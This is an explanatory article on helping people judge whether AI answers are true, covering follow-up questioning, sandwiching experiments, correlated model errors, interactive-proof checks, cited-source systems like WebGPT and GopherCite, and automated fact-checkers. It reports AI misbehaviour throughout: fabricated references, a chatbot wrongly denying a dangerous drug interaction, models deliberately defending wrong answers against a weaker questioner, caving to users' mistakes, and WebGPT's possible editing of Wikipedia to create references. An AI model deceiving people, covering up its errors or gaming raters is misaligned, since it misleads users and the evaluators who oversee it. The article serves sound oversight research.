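# Truthfulness amplification: helping people judge whether AI answers are true

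## What it means to check whether an AI is truthful, and why people need help

Truthfulness amplification means using AI to help people judge whether an AI system's answers are true. It is part of a field called scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems that may be better than their supervisors at the task. The person who judges whether an answer is true is called the evaluator, though in some experiments a second AI model fills this role. Developers use evaluators' judgments to train and test AI systems, but evaluators now have to judge many answers that are beyond their knowledge.

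Pharmacists at Long Island University asked the free version of ChatGPT whether Paxlovid, an antiviral for COVID-19, interacts with verapamil, a drug that lowers blood pressure. It answered that no interactions had been reported. In fact, the combination can lower blood pressure too far, as Sara Grossman, one of the study's lead authors, explains in the American Society of Health-System Pharmacists' *Failing to check AI-generated advice could endanger patients* (2023). A patient who got this answer could not spot the error by reading it, because the answer would read exactly the same if it were true.

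The obvious ways to check an answer are less helpful than one would hope. The patient could ask for references, but when the pharmacists did this, ChatGPT gave them in only eight of its 39 answers, and all eight included references that do not exist. An online interaction checker is a better option, but *A comparison of five different drug-drug interaction checkers* found that five widely used ones agreed poorly about a common class of antidepressants, with Drugs.com flagging the most interactions and Micromedex the fewest. The patient could also ask another AI model to check the answer. *Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots* describes a test of this approach on 6,291 answers from rheumatology chatbots, in which the model's ratings agreed only weakly with physicians'. Human experts can also check answers, but they are slow.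 In the ChatGPT study, the pharmacists researched each question themselves and a second investigator reviewed every answer. They still had to drop six of their original 45 questions because there was too little literature to answer them.

The ChatGPT of 2023 is long out of date. *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information* reports highly accurate answers from two later chatbots, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini, though on different drugs. Evaluating answers is still difficult when chatbots are more accurate, and in one way it is harder, because people have less reason to check a system that is usually right. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) observes that the language model GPT-3's falsehoods did little harm partly because it was wrong so often that most people knew not to trust it.

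### Truthful, honest, negligent

Checking an answer requires some idea of what it should be checked against. Evans and colleagues separate three properties, which in their strictest form apply to every statement S:

- A system is *truthful* if, whenever it states S, S is true.
- A system is *honest* if, whenever it states S, it believes S.
- A system is *undeluded* if, whenever it believes S, S is true.

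A system that is both honest and undeluded is therefore truthful. An honest system with false beliefs can still state falsehoods. A system that has no beliefs and never makes a statement counts as honest, undeluded and truthful, so we also have to require useful answers. In practice, Evans and colleagues call a system truthful if it rarely states falsehoods.

An honest answer can still be false, as one of the rheumatology chatbots shows. Its developers had loaded it with treatment guidelines. It answered that none of the drugs called JAK inhibitors had specific approval for ankylosing spondylitis, a form of spinal arthritis. The guideline implied this but was out of date. If we are willing to treat the guideline as what the chatbot believed, then its false answer was honest.

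It is unclear what beliefs, if any, we can ascribe to present-day language models. This is a main reason why Evans and colleagues would rather judge whether a system's statements are true than whether it believes them. They also worry that if training rewards a system for some useful falsehood and penalises it for saying what it does not believe, the system can satisfy both demands by coming to believe the falsehood. And a large system may have many parts, like a company whose spokesperson sincerely passes on a claim that her colleagues know to be wrong. The public then hears something false, even though no part of the system has contradicted its own beliefs.

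A system can be truthful in this narrow sense and still mislead people. Suppose the chatbot had told the patient that Paxlovid treats COVID-19 and that verapamil treats high blood pressure. Both statements are true, but a patient who had asked about taking the two together could easily read the reply as permission. Such omissions can happen without bad intent, and even the accurate answers from Copilot and Gemini were only moderately complete. Evans and colleagues would also like AI systems to be clear, informative and open about the limits of their knowledge, but they think these qualities are too vague to enforce, so they start with avoiding falsehoods.

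Even that target is too strict, since nobody has a complete list of truths and no system can avoid every mistake. So they propose that AI systems should avoid *negligent falsehoods*, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as such. How much doubt is acceptable depends on the subject and on how confidently the system spoke. Feasibility depends on the information the system had and on what AI could understand at the time. The system's reason for making the statement is irrelevant.

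For example, an AI that sells hats might claim that they block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only the UVB part. The claim is negligent if almost all other AI systems in the same trade would have given a more accurate answer or admitted that they did not know. Evaluators compare the system with others because, if they judged it only against its own capabilities, a company could excuse falsehoods by deploying a weak system.

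We can't yet tell whether the Paxlovid answer was negligent by this standard. The pharmacists showed that it was false, but we would also need to know how comparable systems of the time handled the question. The rheumatology chatbot's answer is easier to excuse because it followed the document the chatbot had. Evans and colleagues would plausibly hold the developer responsible instead, if the developer should have supplied a newer document.

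### Why the evaluator's errors end up in the model

Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate the chatbot's answers, or pick the better of two, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict these ratings. Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Whether an answer is true affects this training only through the raters' judgments. If raters reliably give false answers lower ratings, the chatbot may learn to be truthful, and Evans and colleagues count careful human feedback among the first steps towards truthful AI. But if lay raters approve the answer about Paxlovid because it is clear and reassuring, the training rewards an answer that pharmacists know is wrong.

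Some rating errors are harmless because pooling the ratings corrects them. If five raters each judge an answer correctly 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 94% of the time, so a model that learns from the majority can do better than the typical rater. But if each rater is right only 40% of the time, because the false answer is more plausible, pooling lowers accuracy to about 32%.

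In an early success of RLHF, Stiennon and colleagues (2020) trained a model to summarise Reddit posts, and its summaries were better than those the posts' own writers had supplied. Cotra (2021) notes in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* that the model exceeded what the human workers could evaluate only to the extent that the researchers improved the workers' evaluations, through quality control, training and ways of combining ratings. When the researchers optimised too hard against the reward model, the summaries became repetitive and offensive.

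Unless something else helps, a model trained on human verdicts can be no more reliably truthful than those verdicts, even after pooling and quality control. Generalisation might help, if a model that learns to answer truthfully where people can check also does so where they can't. Evans and colleagues think it is very unclear whether this would happen, and a model might instead learn what convinces its raters. The alternative is to improve the verdicts. Otherwise, an evaluator who meets a claim beyond her knowledge must either penalise it or trust it.

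### Two senses of the name

Evans and colleagues gave the name "truthfulness amplification" to asking an AI system further questions about an answer it has given, to find out whether that answer was misleading or not fully true. For example, they suggest asking whether a day of independent research would significantly change the user's mind. The procedure can increase the user's trust, but only if the system is already fairly truthful. The system must be willing to answer, seldom state negligent falsehoods, and never tell a new falsehood to cover up an old mistake.

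They separately describe AI-assisted supervision during training, which they call *bootstrapping*. A person judges statements with help from many copies of the current model, and the next model learns to imitate those judgements. That model then assists the person in the following round. In the simplest version, the assistant is a search engine, and the model learns from the judgements of a person who can use Google Search. The hope is that supervision improves as the models do.

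Evans and colleagues relate their term "truthfulness amplification" to iterated amplification, the AI researcher Paul Christiano's scheme for training models in this stepwise way, but they do not use the term for the stepwise procedure itself. In a broad sense, the term fits both procedures and any other AI help that lets an evaluator judge truth better than she could alone.

Besides follow-up questions, researchers have proposed several kinds of help. An AI system can attach sources to its claims, so the evaluator has more to read than the claim itself. It can help split a large question into parts small enough for a person to judge. It can write a critique that states what is wrong with an answer. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a less capable judge picks the winner. Cotra adds simpler kinds of help, such as explaining technical terms or summarising the relevant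 papers.

### How to test the help

Help for evaluators is hard to test. If an evaluator can't tell true answers from false ones, an experimenter who knows no more than the evaluator can't tell whether the help made the evaluator more accurate.

Cotra proposed running the test on tasks where some people do know the answers. The model should be more capable than one group of people and less capable than another, so that it is "sandwiched" between them. Researchers would then look for a way to help the less capable group reproduce the judgements of the more capable one. For example, people who know very little economics might try to train a model to answer economics questions as well as one that economists had trained. People who speak only English might try to do the same for French translation, with at most a French dictionary to help them.

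*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) develops this in more detail. The non-experts may use the model however they like, but they get no help from the experts, not even material the experts wrote beforehand. They continue until they are convinced that the model performs well, and only then do the experts examine the result. If it is poor, the researchers revise the method and start again. They want a method that lets non-experts succeed on the first attempt without anyone checking their work, since people would be in that position with a system that outperformed every expert.

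Question-answering experiments compare four scores. Suppose that non-experts alone get 50% of the questions right, the AI alone gets 70%, and experts get 90%. If non-experts with AI help get 70%, they have gained 20 points, but they could have done so by copying the AI's answers without checking them. A score above 70% is much better evidence of checking, because it suggests that they kept some of the AI's true claims and rejected some of its false ones. The gap between their score and 90% measures what the help failed to supply.

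The AI's score when it works alone depends on how researchers question it, and a method that understates this score would make the human contribution look larger than it is. Bowman and colleagues therefore questioned their model in several ways. They asked for an answer directly, and on one of their two tasks they also showed the model five solved examples first. In the most demanding version, they had it reason step by step twenty times and used the reasoning that a preference model rated best.

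Researchers also need questions that non-experts cannot answer on their own. One option is to ask questions that require specialised knowledge. Bowman and colleagues took multiple-choice questions from practice tests for school, university and professional exams. Another is to let the AI see a text that the evaluator cannot see or does not have time to finish. For this they used questions about stories of about 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read, and gave people five minutes. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (Bowman, 2023) presents a harder set, GPQA, written by people with PhD-level training in biology, chemistry or physics. Others in the same subfield can answer these questions, but scientists from a different field mostly cannot, even after searching online for half an hour or more. The model also has to be capable enough for the questions, and Bowman judged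 the models of 2023 too weak to act as debaters on GPQA.

In their own experiment, Bowman and colleagues relaxed the design considerably. Participants could talk to the model but not retrain it. The experiment used an answer key instead of live experts and took the expert scores from published estimates. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which encouraged them to try out strategies. However, this meant they did not have to decide without an answer key that a method had become reliable, which is one of the hardest parts of real oversight.

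Five people worked on each task, and in both groups one person did far better without help than the other four, scoring 84% against 57% on the exam questions and 89% against 49% on the stories. These two people also beat the model. Bowman and colleagues could not fully rule out cheating but thought the two were unusually good at trivia and speed-reading. They left both out of the results because the sandwich design requires non-experts who do worse than the model. They acknowledge that leaving such people out makes it harder to observe cases where the model's help does no good.

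## Asking the AI follow-up questions

The simplest way to check an AI system's answer is to ask the same system follow-up questions. Evans and colleagues think this can help when the system has made a mistake, and also when it is misleading the user, either with true statements that give a false impression or with falsehoods too subtle to count as negligent.

A user can guard against deception by asking a question that the system cannot answer misleadingly without stating a clear falsehood. Suppose a system has told a patient only what Paxlovid and verapamil each treat. She could ask whether a day of independent research would change her mind about combining them. Answering "no" would be false, and it would be a negligent falsehood if a capable system could have known that. A system that avoids negligent falsehoods has to say "yes" or admit that it is unsure, and either answer gives her a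 reason to look further.

Usually nobody does the day of research, so it is hard to tell afterwards which answer was true. Evans and colleagues also imagine an independent firm, the "AI Auditors", that judges whether AI systems have misled people. A user could ask the AI whether the AI Auditors would consider the last three minutes of conversation misleading. If the firm had published enough of its past judgements, one answer would be clearly truthful and the other negligently false.

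Users can also ask the system about itself, for example whether it chose a statement to convince them of something, or whether it has told them everything it knows. These answers are harder to evaluate because, until reliable tools exist for inspecting a system's internals, evaluators have only indirect evidence, such as whether the system's other behaviour fits the beliefs it claims to have. Evans and colleagues expect that such evidence will often not be enough.

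To catch mistakes, the user asks several questions relevant to the same point. The patient could ask how the body clears verapamil, whether Paxlovid interferes with that, and what too much verapamil does to blood pressure. If the replies contradict the first answer, she knows something is wrong. She could also ask whether the first answer would pass a stricter test for negligence than usual. An unsure system would risk a negligent falsehood by saying "yes."

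### How much an agreement is worth

Checking an answer with follow-up questions depends on the system agreeing with its right answers more often than with its wrong ones. Suppose the first answer is right with probability 0.8, and a follow-up reply agrees with it with probability 0.9 if it is right and 0.3 if it is wrong.

The odds that the answer is right start at 4 to 1. An agreement is three times as likely if the answer is right as if it is wrong, so each independent agreement triples the odds. Three independent agreements raise the odds to 108 to 1, a probability of about 99%. A disagreement is seven times as likely if the answer is wrong, so one disagreement at the start would lower the odds to 4 to 7, or about 36%.

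If the three replies are fully correlated, the second and third add no evidence, so the odds triple only once, to 12 to 1, or about 92%. If the system always confirms its first answer, right or wrong, the user's confidence should stay at 80% however many questions she asks.

Agreement can even be evidence against an answer. If the system always defends its wrong answers but contradicts its right ones 10% of the time by accident, three agreements lower the probability that the answer is right to about 74%.

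A user normally doesn't know which kind of system she is talking to. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that it always defends itself and a 90% chance that its replies are independent, as in the first case. Her confidence in the answer peaks at about 96% after the system has agreed with itself four times. Further agreements lower her confidence slightly, because each one makes it more likely that the system always defends itself.

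So the system must answer follow-up questions without covering up its mistakes, and its errors must be at least partly independent.

### People questioning an unreliable assistant

Evans and colleagues hope that most systems would answer follow-up questions because refusing would look suspicious. In the 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people had no trouble getting answers from a chatbot that its developers had trained only to be helpful. A company's sales chatbot might be less forthcoming about the company's products.

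The chatbot was a now-obsolete language model with 52 billion parameters. Participants used it to answer 100 questions, either exam questions from a collection called MMLU or timed questions about stories from one called QuALITY. They then answered 100 different questions without it. For each task, the table shows the average accuracy of the four participants whose results the researchers kept.

| | Exam questions | Timed story questions |
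|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Chatbot alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the chatbot | 75% | 77% |
| Combined vote of people with the chatbot | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People with the chatbot beat the chatbot alone by about ten points on both tasks, so they must have done more than copy its answers. On the exam questions, some asked for definitions and individual facts before they asked the full question. One participant wrote that this kept them from being primed by the chatbot's false answers. Participants learned to trust its facts more than its arithmetic or its long chains of reasoning.

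Participants also asked about each of the four options separately, as a true-or-false question, and reset the conversation in between. A reset removes the earlier exchange from the chatbot's input, so its earlier answer can't influence the next one, though it could still make the same mistake. They reset the chatbot twice per exam question on average, in conversations of about eleven turns.

On the stories, participants asked the chatbot to quote the passage containing the answer, then looked for the quotation in the text. Part of that gain came from having a source to check, so the exam questions are the better test of follow-up questions alone.

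Questioning also made people more confident, and on the exam questions their confidence grew more than their accuracy. Average confidence rose from 54% when they worked alone to 80% with the chatbot, while accuracy rose from 57% to 75%. Combined votes at 99% confidence, the highest possible, were right only 81% of the time. Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept false claims that sounded confident and plausible because they knew too little about the subject to challenge them.

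The chatbot also had the opposite fault. It readily changed its answers when participants corrected it, which was useful when they were right, but it also accepted their misunderstandings. If a system gives up right answers as easily as wrong ones, a changed answer is no more informative than a confirmation from a system that rarely changes its answers.

### Are the errors independent?

The simplest follow-up is to ask the same question again. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed a large test of this by 53 participants in a graduate computer science course. They wrote their own prompts and put difficult science questions from GPQA to models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, asking each question 50 times.

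In 77% of the cases, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time. Its usual answer was right in 52% of those cases, only slightly more than the 48% across all cases. Rewording the question did not help much either. On 28% of the questions, GPT-4.1 was consistently wrong for every participant who tested the question, though on average only two or three participants tested each one.

The smaller GPT-4.1 mini gave consistent answers less often and was slightly more accurate. When participants had it reason step by step, 28% of its high-agreement answers were wrong, so agreement is better evidence of accuracy for some models and prompts than for others. Good follow-up questions should also work better than repeating the same question, because they test the claim in different ways. But they only appear to be independent tests if all the replies depend on the same false premise.

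It is natural to turn to a different company's model for a second opinion. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Their data came from two public leaderboards that use multiple-choice questions:

- Among 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%.
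- Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, they did so 42% of the time, against 13% for random choice.

Models from the same company made more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed. This is a problem for evaluators, who would want to consult the most accurate models. Kim and colleagues also had models judge other models' answers. The judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have made the same mistake.

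Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, and people would probably share errors on them too. But when two models choose the same wrong option, their agreement misleads the evaluator just as much, whatever the cause.

More recent results are similar. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84% of the questions, compared with 91% for the best single model. Some of this difference may come from giving weak models the same vote as strong ones. For 98% of the questions, at least one model was right, but an evaluator who doesn't know the law can't tell which one.

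### Does the system cover up its mistakes?

Evans and colleagues propose a test for cover-ups. They doubt that anyone can build a system that never states a negligent falsehood, because current deep learning systems behave erratically on some inputs. But they think a system might meet the weaker standard of never lying to defend an earlier mistake, even in the worst case.

Evaluators would first search for inputs that lead the system to produce a falsehood. They would then use a program, perhaps a neural network trained for the purpose, to ask follow-up questions. The system passes if, after every falsehood, it revises its answer when given contrary evidence and does not produce an unreasonable number of further negligent falsehoods. Evans and colleagues offer this as one idea that later research may refine or reject.

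Evaluators can only run this test where they already know that the first answer is false, and a system might behave differently when real users ask it other questions. A system can also do well on the test by giving in too easily. The chatbot in the 2022 experiment accepted corrections so readily that it might have done well. Evaluators would need to challenge right answers too and check that the system stands by them.

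Programs that ask follow-up questions already exist. In Chain-of-Verification, an early version from 2024, a model asks itself questions to check its answer before revising it. Newer work uses a separate model to ask the questions. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) reports experiments in which one model gives an answer with supporting claims and a second model accepts the answer, rejects it or challenges its weakest part.

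In one experiment, researchers gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 the correct answers to 198 GPQA questions and told it to defend a wrong answer to each. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then questioned it. Sonnet never switched to the correct answer, and Haiku accepted the wrong one in 6% of the conversations. When the researchers also told Sonnet to keep up a convincing defence and that its questioner was a smaller model, the rate at which Haiku accepted wrong answers rose to 9%, but this difference could be due to chance.

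These figures overstate how well the questioner does. When Sonnet answered the same questions normally, Haiku accepted 15% of Sonnet's wrong first answers without any revision. A likely reason is that the deliberate lies covered all the questions, including those Haiku could answer by itself. Sonnet's sincere mistakes were on questions it found hard, and Haiku probably found many of them hard too.

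Haiku accepted 67% of Sonnet's right first answers on GPQA, so its acceptance was still good evidence, multiplying the odds that an answer was right by about 4.5. That is more than an agreement does in the worked example. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set of questions, Haiku accepted 32% of the wrong first answers and only 25% of the right ones. A user who relied on its acceptance there would have done slightly worse than one who ignored it. A stronger pair did better on the same questions. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted 74% of GPT-5.5's right first answers and 37% of its wrong ones.

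### Questioning as an interactive proof

These acceptance rates are averages over particular questions and ways of lying. Zhang and colleagues also ask when a person questioning an AI can have a guarantee against every possible way of lying.

Zhang and colleagues start from interactive proofs, an idea in theoretical computer science. A powerful prover claims that something is true, and a much weaker verifier tests the claim by asking questions that are likely to expose a false claim however the prover answers. In the classical theory, the verifier is an algorithm that runs without error. Zhang and colleagues replace it with a person, who sometimes makes mistakes.

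Suppose an AI writes a conference schedule and claims it has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement the schedule must meet, such as no overlap between a speaker's two sessions. She picks one at random, asks the AI for the relevant entries, and compares them with the original records. If there are 100 requirements and the schedule breaks at least one, each check has at least a 1% chance of finding a problem. The AI cannot explain the problem away, because the organiser compares its reply with records it does not control.

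The guarantee rests on two numbers for each check:

- *q* is the most often that a false claim can pass the check when the person carries it out correctly. In the schedule example, *q* is 0.99.
- *c* is the least often that the person carries the check out correctly, whatever the AI has replied.

To expose a false claim, the person must carry out the check correctly and the claim must fail it. This happens with probability at least *c*(1 − *q*). In the worst case, every check that she gets wrong counts as a pass. A false claim therefore passes with probability at most

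1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

Before starting, the person chooses the highest risk of accepting a false claim that she will tolerate, say 5%. She rejects the claim if it fails any check, and accepts it once it has passed enough checks that the product of their bounds is at most 0.05. Zhang and colleagues prove that she will then accept a false claim at most 5% of the time, whatever the AI does. The proof does not assume that the checks are independent, but each bound must hold regardless of what happened earlier in the conversation.

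A review can also reject a true claim if the person makes a mistake or the AI replies inadequately. The chance of accepting a true claim is at least the product, over all the checks, of the probability that the AI replies adequately and the probability that the person checks correctly. This product shrinks as the review gets longer, so a review has to be long enough to catch false claims but short enough to accept true ones.

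In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a false claim passes a correctly executed check at most 20% of the time. The AI always replies adequately, and the person is right 98.5% of the time in the first round and slightly less often in each later round. To accept at most 10% of false claims and at least 80% of true ones, she can plan any number of checks from two to eleven.

No conversation length works for the conference schedule. If the organiser carries out each check correctly 90% of the time, a false claim passes each check with probability at most 0.991, so she needs 332 passed checks to reduce her risk of accepting one to 5%. A correct schedule's guaranteed chance of passing that many checks is practically zero. If she spends four rounds out of five on questions that the conversation suggests to her, and only one on a random requirement, she needs 1,663 passed checks, because only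 the random ones count towards the guarantee. She would do better to go through all 100 requirements once.

Several small checks can be better than one big one. Suppose an AI claims to have multiplied two large matrices (tables of numbers). A person could redo the multiplication, which would settle the question if she made no mistakes. She could also use a known shortcut, which multiplies the matrices by a random list of zeros and ones and compares the results. A wrong product passes this check at most half the time. Under the error rates that Zhang and colleagues assume, a person who redoes the multiplication accepts a wrong product up to 6.2% of the time, compared with at most 3.3% for five of the small checks. The five checks also accept a right product at least 91% of the time. The comparison depends on how hard each task is for a person. If the full multiplication is somewhat easier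 than they assumed, it also meets the targets for both rejecting wrong products and accepting right ones.

The follow-up questions that Evans and colleagues suggest fit this scheme badly. If the patient asks whether a day of research would change her mind, a system willing to lie, like the self-defending system in the worked example, can always say "no". Then *q* is 1, the combined bound is also 1, and her risk stays the same however often she asks. Checking a reply against something outside the system's control would give her some protection, but unlike the organiser, she has no complete list of requirements to draw from at random.

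The value of *c* is also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues have not tested their procedure on people. An average success rate from an experiment would not be enough, because the bound has to hold for each check and against every reply, including accurate replies that the AI has worded to make the check harder.

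## Giving the evaluator sources: WebGPT, GopherCite and claim-by-claim checking

A system that always defends its answers can make follow-up questions useless, but it can't change the text of a drug's official label. If the chatbot had to attach a passage about Paxlovid and verapamil to its answer, the patient could compare the two without knowing any pharmacology. She would be judging whether the passage supports the answer instead of whether the answer is true.

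Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) argue in *WebGPT* that it is much easier to judge whether a source supports a claim than whether the claim is true. Judging the truth of an arbitrary claim often takes expertise, even with a search engine, while judging support mostly takes careful reading. Researchers can also write clearer instructions for judging support, so raters should agree more often.

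But a supported claim can still be false. The chatbot might quote an internet forum, or a label that predates the discovery of the interaction. It might quote the one study that found no interaction and leave out five that did. Or it might cut the sentence that limits the finding to healthy volunteers. In each case the patient could correctly conclude that the passage supports the answer and then take a dangerous combination of drugs.

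### WebGPT

OpenAI's WebGPT was a version of GPT-3 that could use a simple text browser. With each command, it could search Bing, follow a link, scroll, find text or quote an extract. The browser stored each extract with the page's title and domain. After at most 100 commands, the model wrote an answer from the extracts.

WebGPT could read the web but not edit it. Nakano and colleagues point out that a model with access to web forms could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference, and that training would probably reinforce this behavior if the model happened to try it.

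People first gave the model about 6,000 demonstrations of how to use the browser. Most of the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Raters then compared about 21,500 pairs of answers, and OpenAI used these comparisons to train and test a reward model. The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest.

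In the full rating procedure, raters judged how trustworthy each answer's sources were, then marked how well supported and how relevant each claim was. They compared the two answers on several criteria before choosing the better one overall. A comparison took about ten minutes, but for most of the project raters could usually skip everything except the overall choice, which was the only part OpenAI used for training. Raters did not have to do their own research. They counted a claim as supported if a reliable reference backed it up or if it was common knowledge.

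Raters preferred WebGPT's answers 56% of the time to those the human demonstrators wrote using the same browser, and 69% of the time to the highest-voted Reddit answers. For the Reddit comparison, OpenAI removed WebGPT's citations, hired new raters and gave them much shorter instructions.

TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, measures how many answers are true, which preferences don't. On it, 75% of WebGPT's answers were true and 54% were both true and informative, which was better than GPT-3 but worse than people. One false answer was that you can make a wish come true by the power of thought. Nakano and colleagues warn that their training rewards a model for choosing references that raters will find convincing, even if they misrepresent the evidence as a whole.

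### Can stricter rules for sources help?

Soren Dunn, a summer research fellow at the University of Chicago, tried the WebGPT rating procedure and reports in *Improving Human Evaluation of Factual Accuracy in Language Models* that in many cases the instructions were ambiguous or led to a misleading final rating. He objects in particular to the common knowledge category, because people disagree about what counts as common knowledge and much of it is inaccurate. A rater who shares a popular misconception could mark it as supported without any source.

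Dunn dropped this category and tested a series of stricter procedures on false claims he had chosen to defeat them. He first required one reputable source, then a source that met a higher standard, then several sources. In the strictest version, the evaluator also had to find another reputable source herself.

The claim "Scientists have conclusively shown the existence of precognition" passed every version of the procedure. Dunn found direct or indirect support for it in a reference dictionary, a CBC news article, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and two books by academics. He counted a source as support whenever someone could reasonably read it that way, which made false claims more likely to pass. Still, raters who don't know a subject may well read sources just as generously.

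The evaluator's own search did not help much because it drew on the same pool of sources. Dunn suspects that believers in precognition use the word "precognition" more than sceptics do, so a search for it would mostly find pages written by believers. Several sources can therefore share an error, just as several AI models can.

### GopherCite

DeepMind's GopherCite gave raters less to read. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes how the system sent the user's question to Google and passed the resulting pages to a language model with 280 billion parameters. The model wrote an answer and gave a single supporting quotation. DeepMind constrained the model's output so that every quotation matched the source word for word.

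Raters answered two questions about each response:

- Is the answer *plausible*, meaning a reasonable and relevant reply?
- Is it *supported*, meaning that the quotation is enough to convince you that the whole answer is true?

If raters happened to know that an answer was false, they had to mark it as unsupported.

On 115 short factual questions, 80% of the answers from GopherCite's best version were both plausible and supported, compared with 84% of reference answers with passages that people had selected. On 121 ELI5 questions, which need longer explanations, GopherCite scored 67%. When it declined to answer the 30% of questions where its answers had the lowest reward-model scores, its scores on the rest rose to about 90% for the factual questions and 80% for ELI5.

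GopherCite's results on TruthfulQA show that an answer can be supported by a quotation without being true. Raters marked 59% of its answers as plausible and supported. When raters judged the answers without the quotations and compared them with lists of correct and incorrect answers, only 22% were truthful and informative. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. The raters' comments suggest that they knew such answers weren't literally true.

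Menick and colleagues think the quotation format is part of the problem. If no page says that Red Bull can't make people grow wings, there is nothing to quote in support of that true answer. It is also hard to find one short quotation showing that no US president was an AI researcher, since this would normally take a list of every president's occupations.

WebGPT did much better on the same benchmark, scoring 54%. Its raters were told to consider whether sources were trustworthy, while GopherCite used pages from any site. This may explain some of the difference, but the two systems also used different models and search engines. Menick and colleagues doubt that a list of approved sources would be enough, because no list would cover every subject and even Wikipedia contains errors. They suggest giving raters more AI help, such as a second system that looks for quotations against the claim.

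### Checking every claim by machine

A single quotation is a poor check on a long answer, which may contain dozens of claims. Google DeepMind's SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), from 2024, has a language model check them one by one. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, describe its steps, which we can follow with a claim from an actor's biography:

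1. The model splits the answer into single facts, such as "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford."
2. It rewrites each fact so that it makes sense alone. "The film" becomes "*The Devil's Advocate*."
3. It removes facts that are irrelevant to the question.
4. It writes a Google query for each remaining fact and reads the results. By default it does this five times.
5. It decides whether the results support the fact.

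Zhao and colleagues tested SAFE on 786 facts from AI-written biographies. Three people with full internet access checked each fact, and SAFE agreed with their majority verdict 84% of the time. Zhao and colleagues counted every disagreement with the majority as a mistake by SAFE, even though the three people did not always agree with each other. Checking an answer cost $0.49 and took almost 29 minutes when SAFE checked the facts one after another.

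More searching did not make the checker more accurate. Zhao and colleagues built a version that first compares each fact with a Wikipedia page and makes one Google search only if the page does not support the fact. This version agreed with people 89% of the time, cost about seven cents per answer and took about seven minutes. SAFE's repeated searches often returned duplicate results, and the short search extracts lacked context that a full page would have supplied.

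Splitting answers into separate claims is fairly reliable. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 claims that a language model had extracted from answers. Only one misstated the original answer, though another 13 couldn't be understood without it.

However, *DecMetrics* (2025) points out that the score also depends on how finely the model splits the answer. Suppose a chatbot tells the patient that Paxlovid is an antiviral pill for COVID-19 and that it has no interaction with verapamil. If the checker extracts one claim from each half, the answer scores 50%. If it splits the first half into three claims ("antiviral", "pill" and "for COVID-19"), the same answer scores 75%. Either way, the false claim, which could harm her, counts no more than any other.

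### The checkers of 2025 and 2026

Most of SAFE's successors keep its basic design and try to make it faster or more selective. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes three of them. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims. VeriFastScore uses a small model that extracts and checks all the claims in roughly one pass, once it has the evidence. FaStFact skips the search for some claims if the model is already confident about them, and reads longer pieces of documents for the others.

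Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, tested how well newer models judge single claims. They collected 1,913 claims from AI answers to 85 questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. Three professional annotators checked each claim against pages from vetted websites, which cost about $7.50 a claim, or roughly $84 for an average answer. The annotators couldn't find enough evidence to decide on 29% of the claims. About one in five of the rest were false.

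Six models then had to label claims as supported, refuted or lacking enough evidence. Niwa and colleagues scored them on a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing gets about 0.31. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 0.55 from memory, 0.77 when it saw the passage that settled the claim, and 0.70 when it had to find the relevant text among up to ten pages. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 scored 0.60, 0.75 and 0.71. The four smaller open models lost more when they had to find the evidence themselves, and the weakest fell from 0.69 to 0.46.

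All six models were less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on supporting details. When given the right page, Sonnet 5 judged 77% of the details correctly but 67% of the direct answers. GPT-5.1's gap was smaller, 75% versus 71%, and could be due to chance. Because most claims in an AI answer are details, a checker's average accuracy can make it look more useful than it is.

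The smaller models were also more likely to label a claim as supported when they saw the full answer it came from. One of them, LLM-jp-4, labelled 54% of claims as supported when it saw each claim with the deciding passage. This rose to 93% when it also saw the original question and the full answer, although its instructions were to judge only the claim. GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 5 were much less affected.

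### Should people read passages or explanations?

AI can also help evaluators check claims themselves, either by finding passages for them to read or by reading the passages and explaining its verdict. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared these kinds of help in an experiment with 80 online workers. Each worker judged 20 claims, half of them true. Other people had written the claims based on Wikipedia to fool readers.

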